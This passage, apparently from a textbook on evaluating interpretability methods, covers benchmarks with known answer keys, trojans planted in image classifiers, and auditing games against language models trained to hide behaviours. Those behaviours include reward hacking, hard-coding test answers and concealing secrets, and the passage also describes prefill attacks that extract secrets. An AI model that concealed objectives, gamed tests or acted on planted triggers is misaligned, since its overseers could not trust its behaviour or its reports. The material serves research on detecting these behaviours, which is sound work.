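In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train networks to implement a chosen circuit with weights that look like those of an ordinary network. They assign each part of the circuit to an attention head or MLP in a new network. During training, they apply the same interchange interventions to the circuit and the network, and penalise any difference between the results.

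This does not stop the remaining components from interfering. Suppose the circuit computes $3x + 2$, and a network has three components that output

$$a = 3x + 2, \qquad b = x, \qquad c = x, \qquad y = a + b - c$$

Only $a$ has a counterpart in the circuit. For $x = 1$ the output is 5, and patching in $a$ from a run with $x = 4$ gives 14, as the circuit predicts. The network passes every such test. But patching in $b$ from the same run changes the output from 5 to 8, although $b$ should have no effect.

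Strict interchange intervention training adds a penalty for this. For an input $b$ with correct answer $y_b$ and a second input $s$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\left(y_b, M(b)\right) + \ell\left(C_{v \leftarrow s}(b),\, M_{\pi(v) \leftarrow s}(b)\right) + \lambda\,\ell\left(y_b,\, M_{u \leftarrow s}(b)\right)$$

Here $M$ is the network, $C$ is the circuit, and $\pi(v)$ is the component assigned to the circuit's variable $v$. The arrow means that a value comes from the run on $s$. The last term patches a component $u$ that has no counterpart in the circuit, and the answer must stay the same. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until the models passed all the interventions on held-out data.

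The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Their weights are distributed much more like those of naturally trained networks than the weights of Tracr's networks are. They also behave more like naturally trained networks when researchers ablate the components that ACDC rejects.

Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of finding circuits on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests edges with real interventions, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn a mask over the components. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied mainly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two methods. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages the gradient over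 ten points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

The poor result for edge attribution patching may partly reflect how the test networks were made. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they passed every intervention. A method that uses a single gradient would struggle on such networks even if it worked well on ordinary ones. Checking whether another model's gradients are similarly small would help show whether the result applies to it.

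The known circuit is also correct only under some interventions, as Miller and colleagues' argument about ablation would suggest. The strictness penalty requires that the output stay the same when the activation of a component outside the circuit is swapped for its activation on another input. But the component may still add a constant that the network needs. Setting such components to zero changed the outputs, whereas replacing their activations with their averages did not.

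Finding the right heads is only part of an explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that Tracr and InterpBench test whether a method can locate a circuit, and uses InterpBench to build a test of whether an agent can explain what each component does.

### Working out a learned algorithm by hand

If a network is small enough, researchers can work out the algorithm it learned from data and use that algorithm as an answer key, even though nobody designed it. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers solve it by turning numbers into rotations.

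On a clock with $n$ hours, the network represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of $wa$, where $w = 2\pi f/n$ and $f$ is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two inputs with the usual rule for adding angles:

$$\cos(w(a + b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The logit for each possible answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(w(a + b - c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. With $n = 12$ and $f = 1$, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. Their angles add up to 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, the angle for 2.

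With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87, so a little noise could change the output. Adding the scores for $f = 5$ raises the right answer's score to 2, and the next-highest score is 1. Trained transformers used three to eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by analysing the weights and activations and by ablating particular frequencies rather than neurons. Lindner and colleagues add that replacing parts of the network with idealised versions of the algorithm sometimes improved performance. This is unusually strong evidence for the explanation, because substituting an algorithm that left out something important would probably make the network worse.

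But a similar network can learn a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the clock and describes another, the pizza, which simply adds the two vectors:

$$E_a + E_b = 2\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a - b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a + b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w(a + b)}{2}\right)$$

For 8 and 6, the sum points to 210 degrees and has a length of 1.73. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it points the opposite way, to 30 degrees, and has a length of 2, so later layers must treat opposite directions as the same answer. For 10 and 4, the vectors cancel completely, and this frequency gives no information. In the clock, the strength of the signal doesn't depend on how far apart the two inputs are, so researchers can use this difference to tell the algorithms apart.

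Networks switch sharply from one algorithm to the other as their width and attention strength change, and many run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once. A hand-made answer key for one network may therefore be wrong for another that does the same task. The 2025 work on a universal algorithm argues that a more abstract description covers both kinds. If so, a method that reports the shared algorithm is correct at that level of detail but misses the difference between the two kinds, and the answer key has to specify which level is being graded.

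The answer key for a hand-analysed network is itself an interpretation. If a new method reports a component that isn't in the key, the method may be wrong, or the people who made the key may have missed something. This doubt doesn't arise with a compiled network, because its workings are known in advance.

### Describing a function that is already known

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions in words by writing over 2,000 functions and asking language models to describe them. The models could run a function on any input but could not see its code. One function returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. A model that tries only Japan and Germany will miss the exception.

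For functions on numbers and strings, the describer also writes code, which the benchmark tests against the original function. For descriptions in words, a judge model picks which of three examples fits the description. One example comes from the real function and the other two from different functions, so random guessing scores about 0.33.

| Function | How it was scored | GPT-4 choosing its own inputs | GPT-4 given ten examples | Both |
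|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 0.33 | | |
| Strings | Code | 0.23 | | |
| Strings | Words | 0.82 | | |
| One or two concepts, such as road transport | Words | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Facts, such as a country's capital | Words | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

For strings, the descriptions scored 0.82 and the code only 0.23, largely because they were marked differently. The code must give exactly the right output on ten test strings, whereas a vague description can be enough to reject two examples from unrelated functions. The 0.82 is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions were precise, just as the description "animals" scored well for the dog-breed neuron when the other texts were random.

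GPT-4 often began by testing simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which are no help in identifying a function that responds only to arachnids. Giving it ten examples, two of them relevant, fixed much of this problem. The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues tested models from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but the exceptions remain a useful test for any system that describes functions.

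FIND's correct answers for concepts are slightly noisy because the benchmark produces these functions by instructing a language model, Vicuna-13B, to judge whether a word is related to a concept. Its scores averaged 0.85 on words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 on unrelated words. The "road transport" function gave a bus 0.98, a bicycle 0.41 and a train 0.13. FIND also never lets a method inspect a function's internals, so it tests how well a model investigates and describes functions from the outside. A good score provides no evidence about whether the method can find components inside a network.

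### Planting trojans in an image classifier

Researchers can also take a network they don't understand and add one thing they know. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by changing a few of its training images and training it a little longer:

| Trigger | How they planted it | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
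| Patch, such as a smiley | Pasted it onto 1 in 3,000 images and changed the label | 92–98% |
| Style, such as elephant skin | Repainted 1 in 3,000 images in that texture and changed the label | 82–100% |
| Natural object, such as a fork | Changed the label of about 1 in 1,500 images that already contained it | 31–43% |

A smiley made the network classify an image as a bullfrog, and a fork made it classify an image as a cicada. Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on one kind of image. For example, a strawberry made the network label a red wolf as a goose. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also put the trigger on other images without changing their labels. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

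They first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch, and measured how well each method's map correlated with the patch's position. Most methods did little better than an edge detector, if at all, and only occlusion beat it consistently, on both this network and a second one. This fits the earlier recommendation to try occlusion first, although occlusion covers one patch at a time, which suits a trigger that is itself a compact patch.

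This scoring is somewhat unfair to precise maps, because the answer key marks the whole trigger and the network may use only part of it. A patch 64 pixels wide covers about 8% of the image. If the network relied on only a quarter of the patch, such as the smiley's eyes, a perfect map of that quarter would have a correlation of 0.48 with the key.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that synthesise images without access to any pictures of the triggers. They gave each method a target output, such as "bullfrog", used it to produce 100 images, and kept the best ten. For each method, 100 people looked at these images and tried to identify the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people did the same with the images from all nine methods.

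No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time overall, where guessing would give 12.5%. Three of the best methods search for patches that fool the network, and one of these then picks real photographs that produce similar activations. Feature visualisation that builds images from waves was among the worst, and none of the methods worked for the style triggers. Combining all nine methods gave the highest score, but not by a statistically significant margin. Images for the ten internal neurons that most raised the target output were less useful than images for the output itself, possibly because the network uses several neurons together to recognise a trigger.

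The task was easier than a real audit, in which the auditor would not know which of the network's 1,000 outputs to investigate and would have no list of eight candidates. Planted trojans also tend to be stronger than accidental faults. However, a fork changed the answer only 31% of the time, so a method that failed to show a fork had a weaker effect to detect.

In a 2024 competition, teams entered new methods for the same kind of task. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the entries set a new record on the 2023 benchmark, but that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remained difficult.

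TrojAI, a much larger programme, tested whether software can detect trojans. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a network's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when other models are available for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the trojan's bad behaviour. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests.

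Weight analysis can classify a network as trojaned without revealing the trigger, so a high detection score doesn't show that the trojan has been explained. Trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger that people can test. Neither approach transferred easily from images to text, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models. They also say that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain that the model is clean.

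Their finding about "natural trojans" affects every benchmark of this kind. Networks can develop weaknesses similar to planted trojans without any attacker, for example by associating cows with grass. If a detector flags a network from the clean set, this counts as a false alarm because the network is assumed to have no trojans, but the detector may have found a real weakness.

### Comparing methods without a complete key

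*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on four tasks and five models, in two tracks. It uses language models trained in the ordinary way, so there is no complete description of their workings to check the methods against.

One track evaluates circuits of several sizes. The true edges are unknown, so precision and recall can't be calculated. Instead, the track measures how faithful each circuit is to the full model, plots faithfulness against circuit size, and takes the area under the curve. Methods score well if even their small circuits preserve the model's behaviour. Attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over components did best. However, the scores depend on what the test substitutes for the parts left out of the circuit.

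The other track starts with a variable that the task should involve, and each method tries to find where the model stores it. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the scorer changes the variable where a method locates it and checks whether the output changes as expected. The researchers know what the output should be after each change, but not whether the model uses the variable at all, so if every method fails, the model may be solving the task in another way.

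DAS, which learns its directions from examples of the variable, did best in this track. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. This agrees with the comparisons of SAEs and probes, which also tested for variables the researchers had chosen beforehand. In the 2025 shared task, entries that learned non-linear mappings improved substantially on earlier results. A more flexible mapping can find variables that don't lie along a direction, but it can also do more of the computation itself, as the large probe did with random tags. Training the same mapping on a copy of the model with random weights would be a useful control.

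### Methods tuned to the test

A benchmark becomes less informative as researchers adjust their methods to it. *CircuitKIT* (2026) says that circuit discovery has mostly used a standard set of tasks, because it needs pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, which are hard to construct for new tasks. A method can then keep improving on indirect object identification (IOI) because its designers know what the IOI circuit looks like.

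Compiled and specially trained networks make it fairly easy to create new tests. Researchers can write new programs after a method is final, or train a circuit into different attention heads. Rotating the axes of a compiled network would also make its variables harder to find, because they would no longer line up with the axes, but the network would still compute the same thing. TrojAI scored entries on data that its evaluators held back. None of these measures helps if all the test networks share a peculiarity, such as tiny gradients, so a method should also pass tests on networks made in another way.

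### More than one right answer

Even a perfect test network's answer key may not be the only correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could pass the causal tests on one network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the activation space.

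A network with two hidden units shows how this happens. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if exactly one of them is 1:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The answer is "yes" when $y$ exceeds ½. One explanation is that $h_1$ counts the ones and $h_2$ records how far the count exceeds one. Another is that $h_1$ means "at least one input is on" and $h_2$ means "both are on", and the network answers "yes" when $h_1$ is true and $h_2$ is false. Both explanations correctly predict the network's answer for every input and after every interchange intervention on either unit.

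The explanations differ in what they predict for $y$ itself. If we run the network on (0, 1) and patch in $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1), the count becomes 2, so the first explanation correctly predicts $y = 2$. Under the second, $h_1$ only means "true" in both runs, so $y$ should stay at 1. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from checking only the final answer, and a stricter test removes it.

In the earlier OR example, two different circuits work, so a grader who accepts only one of them would mark a correct method wrong. Testing any unexpected circuit with the same interventions as the official one is fairer. If the unexpected circuit passes every test, it belongs in the answer key too. If the official circuit passes and the unexpected one doesn't, the method's answer is wrong.

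Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks, and it is unclear how far the problem of several explanations fitting the same network extends to large ones. A large model has many more components that could substitute for each other, but its varied behaviour also rules out more explanations. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether such explanations have an objective ground truth at all. In practice, a claim like "these heads are enough to produce the answer" can be true even if other explanations also fit, but "this is the model's algorithm" needs evidence against the alternatives.

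### What a pass and a fail each license

Passing such a test shows that a method can find a mechanism like the planted one in a network like the test network. Until a method has recovered a known mechanism, there is little reason to trust its explanations of unknown ones. But a method that passes may still fail on a large language model, which runs many mechanisms at once and stores features in superposition.

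A method's failure on a test network usually counts for more than a success. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in their small models will not give faithful results on leading language models. This is reasonable when the failure comes from something the small and large models share, but too strong when the small model lacks something the method needs. For example, they did not test SAEs because SAEs are designed for networks with many sparse features, and a network that runs a single short program has few.

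| Answer key | What a pass supports | What a fail supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | The method works when variables are separate and weights are clean | The method or its code is faulty, unless it depends on properties of learned networks |
| Network trained to follow a circuit | The method finds the right components among learned weights | It misses them here, and the cause may be unusually small gradients |
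| Algorithm worked out by hand | The method agrees with a well-tested explanation | The method or the explanation is wrong |
| Known function | The description fits the inputs in the test | The describer misses behaviour that it could have discovered |
| Planted trojan | The method can help people recognise a strong trigger | It is unlikely to reveal similar triggers to someone with no list of candidates |
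| Partial key | The method beats its rivals on these tasks | It does worse than they do, though its components may still matter |

The right place to start testing a new circuit method is on a few compiled programs, because a wrong edge there is certainly a mistake and the programmer can trace it. The next test is on InterpBench models that were not used to develop the method, scored with precision and recall as well as AUC. If the method fails both tests, there is little reason to try it on a language model. If it fails only on InterpBench, actually patching each missed edge in the failed cases shows whether the edge has an effect that the method didn't detect.

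## Testing whether the tools reveal hidden behaviour in language models

Planted trojans can show whether a method helps people find a trigger in an image classifier, and a similar test works for language models. Researchers train a model to have a behaviour that it doesn't disclose when asked, such as favouring one country in political discussions, and ask investigators to find it. Some investigators can only talk to the model, while others also get an interpretability tool. If both groups succeed equally often, the tool didn't help, however informative its output looks. Researchers call this test an auditing game and the altered model a model organism.

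In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to hide a reward-hacking objective, which was to get high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four human teams who did not know the objective found it. This shows that an audit can succeed against a model trained to conceal something. But four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed, and people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. Later trials mostly use language models as investigators, because they can repeat an audit as often as researchers need.

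### Secrets that a model uses but won't tell

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows instructions written in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable to people, but refuses to decode them. The third answers questions about health or lifestyle as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

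A smaller language model then read one exchange and guessed the secret. On ordinary prompts, giving it words from the logit lens or SAE features usually raised its success rate. The same kinds of readings from the original model, before it had learned any secret, didn't help, except in the Base64 task, where the original model could already do some decoding. The improvement therefore came from the secret-keeping model's activations rather than from the extra text.

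But a simpler method, the prefill attack, worked better. The researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefill attacks and a related method, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, succeeded over 90% of the time for the Base64 instructions and the user's gender. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret, in which case the logit lens and SAEs cannot detect it.

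### AuditBench: 56 models and one investigating agent

AuditBench covers 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and invented citations. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either conversations that display it or made-up documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways. One method trained it to imitate evasive answers, and the stricter method also penalised confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

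The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
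| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| These three methods without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that runs test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (adding an "honesty" direction to the activations) | 22.3% |

White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped most on models that had learned from documents and had only imitated evasive answers, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, the tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

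This comparison favours the black-box tools somewhat. The helper model could write up to 100 new prompts per call, and the agent could give it a hint about what to test. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools always returned readings from the same 50 prompts. An agent that suspected a bias about AI regulation could therefore ask the helper for prompts on regulation, but could not get SAE features for those prompts. The results show which tools worked best as built, but are weaker evidence about what internal access could achieve.

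### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. To measure the evidence separately, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each tool's outputs to a judge model that knew the planted behaviour, and asked the judge whether the outputs pointed towards that behaviour. They call the difference between the judge's results and the agent's success the tool-to-agent gap.

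One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knows about the cheating can easily connect these features to it, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. The judge's task is easier because it knows the behaviour and only has to recognise evidence for it, while the agent has to guess the behaviour from the evidence. A high score from the judge can therefore overstate how useful a tool would be in a real audit.

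Agents also neglected tools or were misled by them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them.

In the best cases, a tool greatly increased the agent's success rate. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the number of successful runs out of 16 rose from 1 to 8 with SAE features, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with prefilling with a helper model. No white-box tool helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Having these models write the user's messages did help, because they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the models treated people from other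 companies.

### The elicitation confounder

Suppose an investigator uses an SAE to find that a model rejects rental applications from dog owners. If the model would have said so when asked for its reasons, the finding is correct but the SAE was unnecessary. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. Looking inside a model may appear to help even when questioning alone would have revealed the same behaviour.

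They address it by controlling how the models explain themselves. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes-or-no questions about inputs with ten named fields. One task is deciding whether to buy a car, given details such as its year, brand, colour and horsepower. Each model follows a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. For example, a model might answer yes for red cars with more than 200 horsepower and blue cars with less, regardless of the other fields.

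A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned only to answer yes or no, and a third learned to give a false explanation based on fields that their rule doesn't use. The models cover three decision tasks, with 20 models for each combination of task, tree depth and explanation type.

For each model, the investigator saw ten random inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output for the same inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule from this information, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs. Only the extra information differed between conditions. To test questioning the model, the researchers started its reply with its own answer and the word "because", then let it continue.

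Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D, V, W) - \text{Acc}^*(D, V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

$D$ is the set of labelled examples, $V$ is the model's explanation and $W$ is the tool's output. $\text{Acc}^*$ is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the given information. $I$ measures how much the tool's output adds to what the examples and explanation already reveal about the answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. If the explanation states the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. If $I$ is 0.02 (in natural units of information), a tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

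This limit applies to the best possible predictor. A real agent can miss a pattern in the ten examples, and a tool that points it out will improve the agent's accuracy without adding information.

### What helped when the models didn't explain themselves

Field F1 is the F1 score for the fields named in the investigator's rule. If the true rule uses colour and horsepower and the investigator names colour and brand, precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is also 50%.

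| Extra information | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, true explanation | Accuracy, false explanation | Field F1, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
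| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

Asking the models to explain themselves was the best method when they answered truthfully, but it was slightly worse than using the examples alone when their explanations were false. Relevance patching, which estimates a component's effect with a modified gradient, improved accuracy in all three groups. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing never improved it by more than half a point.

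The 4.7-point gain without explanations is modest, and some of it may come from weaknesses in GPT-5.1's reasoning. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that takes a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples. The program used no internal information, although it was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a tree. Its accuracy was 77.1% on models without explanations. On models with false explanations, it was 78.5%, compared with 78.7% for relevance patching. Better use of the same examples therefore provides much of the accuracy gain that relevance patching does. The evidence for relevance patching is stronger on fields, where its F1 without explanations was 78.4%, compared with only 68.0% for the program.

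To predict the answers, the investigator needs to know the thresholds and the outcome of each path through the tree, as well as the fields. A tree that uses four fields has 16 paths. If each is equally likely, ten random examples miss about eight of them. For these trees, relevance patching raised field F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. It helped accuracy most when there were fewer examples. With only three, accuracy in the groups with false or no explanations was about 10 points higher than with the examples alone.

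The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It tested 78 variants but found no new source of information. Its gains over relevance patching were one or two points of accuracy, mostly within the margin of error.

### Why gradients found the right fields

A tool can respond strongly to "colour" because the word appears in the input, even if colour doesn't affect the model's decision. To measure this, Zhong and colleagues computed a score for each of the five two-valued fields in 80 of the car-buying models. For gradient methods, the score was the sum over the field's tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores was explained by the field's identity, how much more by its value, and how much more by whether the rule used the field.

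| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The rule accounts for more than half of the total variation in the relevance patching scores. For the logit lens, nearly half of the total variation depends on which field is being scored, regardless of the rule. Subtracting each field's average score would remove that part, but the rule would still explain only about 4% of the remaining variation. The lens shows what the input is about rather than what changes the answer, which gradients show.

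SAE features may have done poorly partly because of how the researchers scored them. They counted a feature towards a field only if the feature's description mentioned that field, so a useful feature with a bad description would not count. The researchers also used SAEs trained on the original Gemma model without retraining them on the altered copies, so the SAEs may have had no feature for a newly learned rule.

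### How this fits with the failures of saliency maps

Gradients did best on Pando after doing so badly on images, but Pando's task is easier. In a photograph, a heat map can highlight the background without showing whether its colour, texture or blur matters. In Pando, every field has its own words, so finding which words the model is sensitive to also identifies the property. The investigator chooses among ten named fields rather than interpreting thousands of pixels, and can check its guess against labelled examples.

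The results are also consistent with the impossibility theorem for attribution scores. The theorem shows that the scores will fail on some models, whereas Pando reports an average over models that all follow small decision trees. On images, the plain gradient passed the randomisation test, so not all gradient methods failed there.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is artificial. It uses a small model with explicitly labelled fields, whereas a real model's decision may depend on something that no particular words express. The investigator also can't choose its own questions. With four-field rules, an investigator that could change one field at a time would learn much more from each answer, which might help the black-box baseline more than it would help the tools. Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in such a favourable setting are a bad sign for harder ones. This argument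 is reasonable when applied to the logit lens, but less so for SAEs, whose main advantage is suggesting properties that nobody has listed in advance.

### When training damages the model organism

Training a model to have one narrow behaviour can change it in other ways, which may affect the trial. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models without explanations and found that their chat quality had dropped to 85.7% of the original model's score. Their written reasoning on maths problems was also easy to tell apart from the original's. When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no reasons. Questioning may therefore have failed on these models partly because training had damaged their ability to answer, which is different from concealing a reason.

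Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This restored much of what the models had lost. Logit lens results tended to improve most in the models that recovered most in general knowledge and chat quality. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern among 19 models with harmless quirks from an earlier suite, whose creators had reported that interpretability results depend strongly and unpredictably on the training method. Pando's negative result for the logit lens may therefore be partly due to damaged models, although a correlation doesn't show that the lens would have beaten the baseline on undamaged ones.

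Their own trial suggests the relationship is complicated. They trained models with one of three medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 of them. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made audits of the age bias less successful. Without a tool, the agent did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

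Different kinds of damage may also need different remedies. Mixing in ordinary chat data is a common way to stop narrow training from leaving obvious traces in activations. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had left such data out for two of their three kinds of model, and the white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat. But in the medical models, which had almost no such traces to begin with, chat data only made the written reasoning less natural. Wang and colleagues recommend moving the trained weights partway back towards the originals instead:

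$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

With $q = 0.8$, one model showed its age bias as often as before, while its other scores moved closer to the original model's.

Researchers can also introduce unwanted behaviour by mistake. In about 11% of the pairs used for AuditBench's stricter training, the model was trained to imitate a user's message instead of an answer. The models then sometimes kept writing after their answer and invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

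### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on odd behaviours that ordinary models already had. For example, Gemma-3-27B often said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. An investigating agent found that the parameter names "max" and "min" misled the model. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the wrong responses from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30.

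The researchers collected such edits, along with plausible ones that had made little difference. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. They gave it the conversation and let it use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or SAE features. None of these tools improved the predictions on either of the two models studied, even with other predictors and settings.

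The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had worked. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools do better on planted secrets. If a model keeps representing "gold" when nobody has mentioned gold, the word stands out. In the `randomNum` case, the cause was already in the prompt, along with many other things that could have caused the error.

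The trial excluded steering and activation patching because changing the model would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. It did not test gradient methods either. So we still don't know whether relevance patching, the best tool in Pando, would help explain behaviour that nobody planted.

A tool might still be useful if it suggested causes that people would otherwise miss. Karvonen and colleagues checked this for four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This is good evidence that those four discoveries didn't require access to activations. But someone had already noticed and described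 each behaviour, whereas an auditor may first have to find it among thousands of conversations.

Planted behaviours can therefore make tools look better or worse than they would in a real audit. Narrow training may leave traces that make a secret easy to read, or it may damage the model so that neither questions nor tools work normally. The investigators in AuditBench also knew there was something to find, and the scoring didn't penalise their wrong guesses. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) offers a useful compromise by studying Chinese models that withhold information on censored topics. Researchers didn't plant this behaviour for a test, but they can still check whether a method has recovered the truth, because many of the censored facts are public.

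## Running a comparison that can be believed

A small team can compare interpretability methods in about three months if it makes the main choices before seeing any results. Suppose the team wants to know whether relevance patching helps investigators audit a language model that screens rental applications. The model follows a hidden rule, such as rejecting dog owners who earn less than a certain amount, and doesn't explain its decisions.

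### The claim and what would refute it

The claim that relevance patching helps auditors has to be made specific enough to test. For example, it could say that an investigator who has seen ten of the model's decisions will predict its other decisions more accurately with relevance patching scores for those ten than without them. The team also has to choose the smallest gain that would justify using the tool, say 3 percentage points. If the 90% interval for the gain lies entirely above zero, the result supports the claim. If it lies entirely below 3 points, the tool isn't worth using for this task. If it runs from below zero to above 3 points, the result is inconclusive.

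A narrow claim is better for a first project. A broader one, such as that the tool helps people find hidden rules of any kind, would matter more if true, but one failed trial would hardly count against it because its defenders could blame the kind of rule. To check the claim's wording, one team member can invent a few sets of results and ask the others which sets would refute it. If they disagree, the claim needs rewriting.

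### Choosing a target

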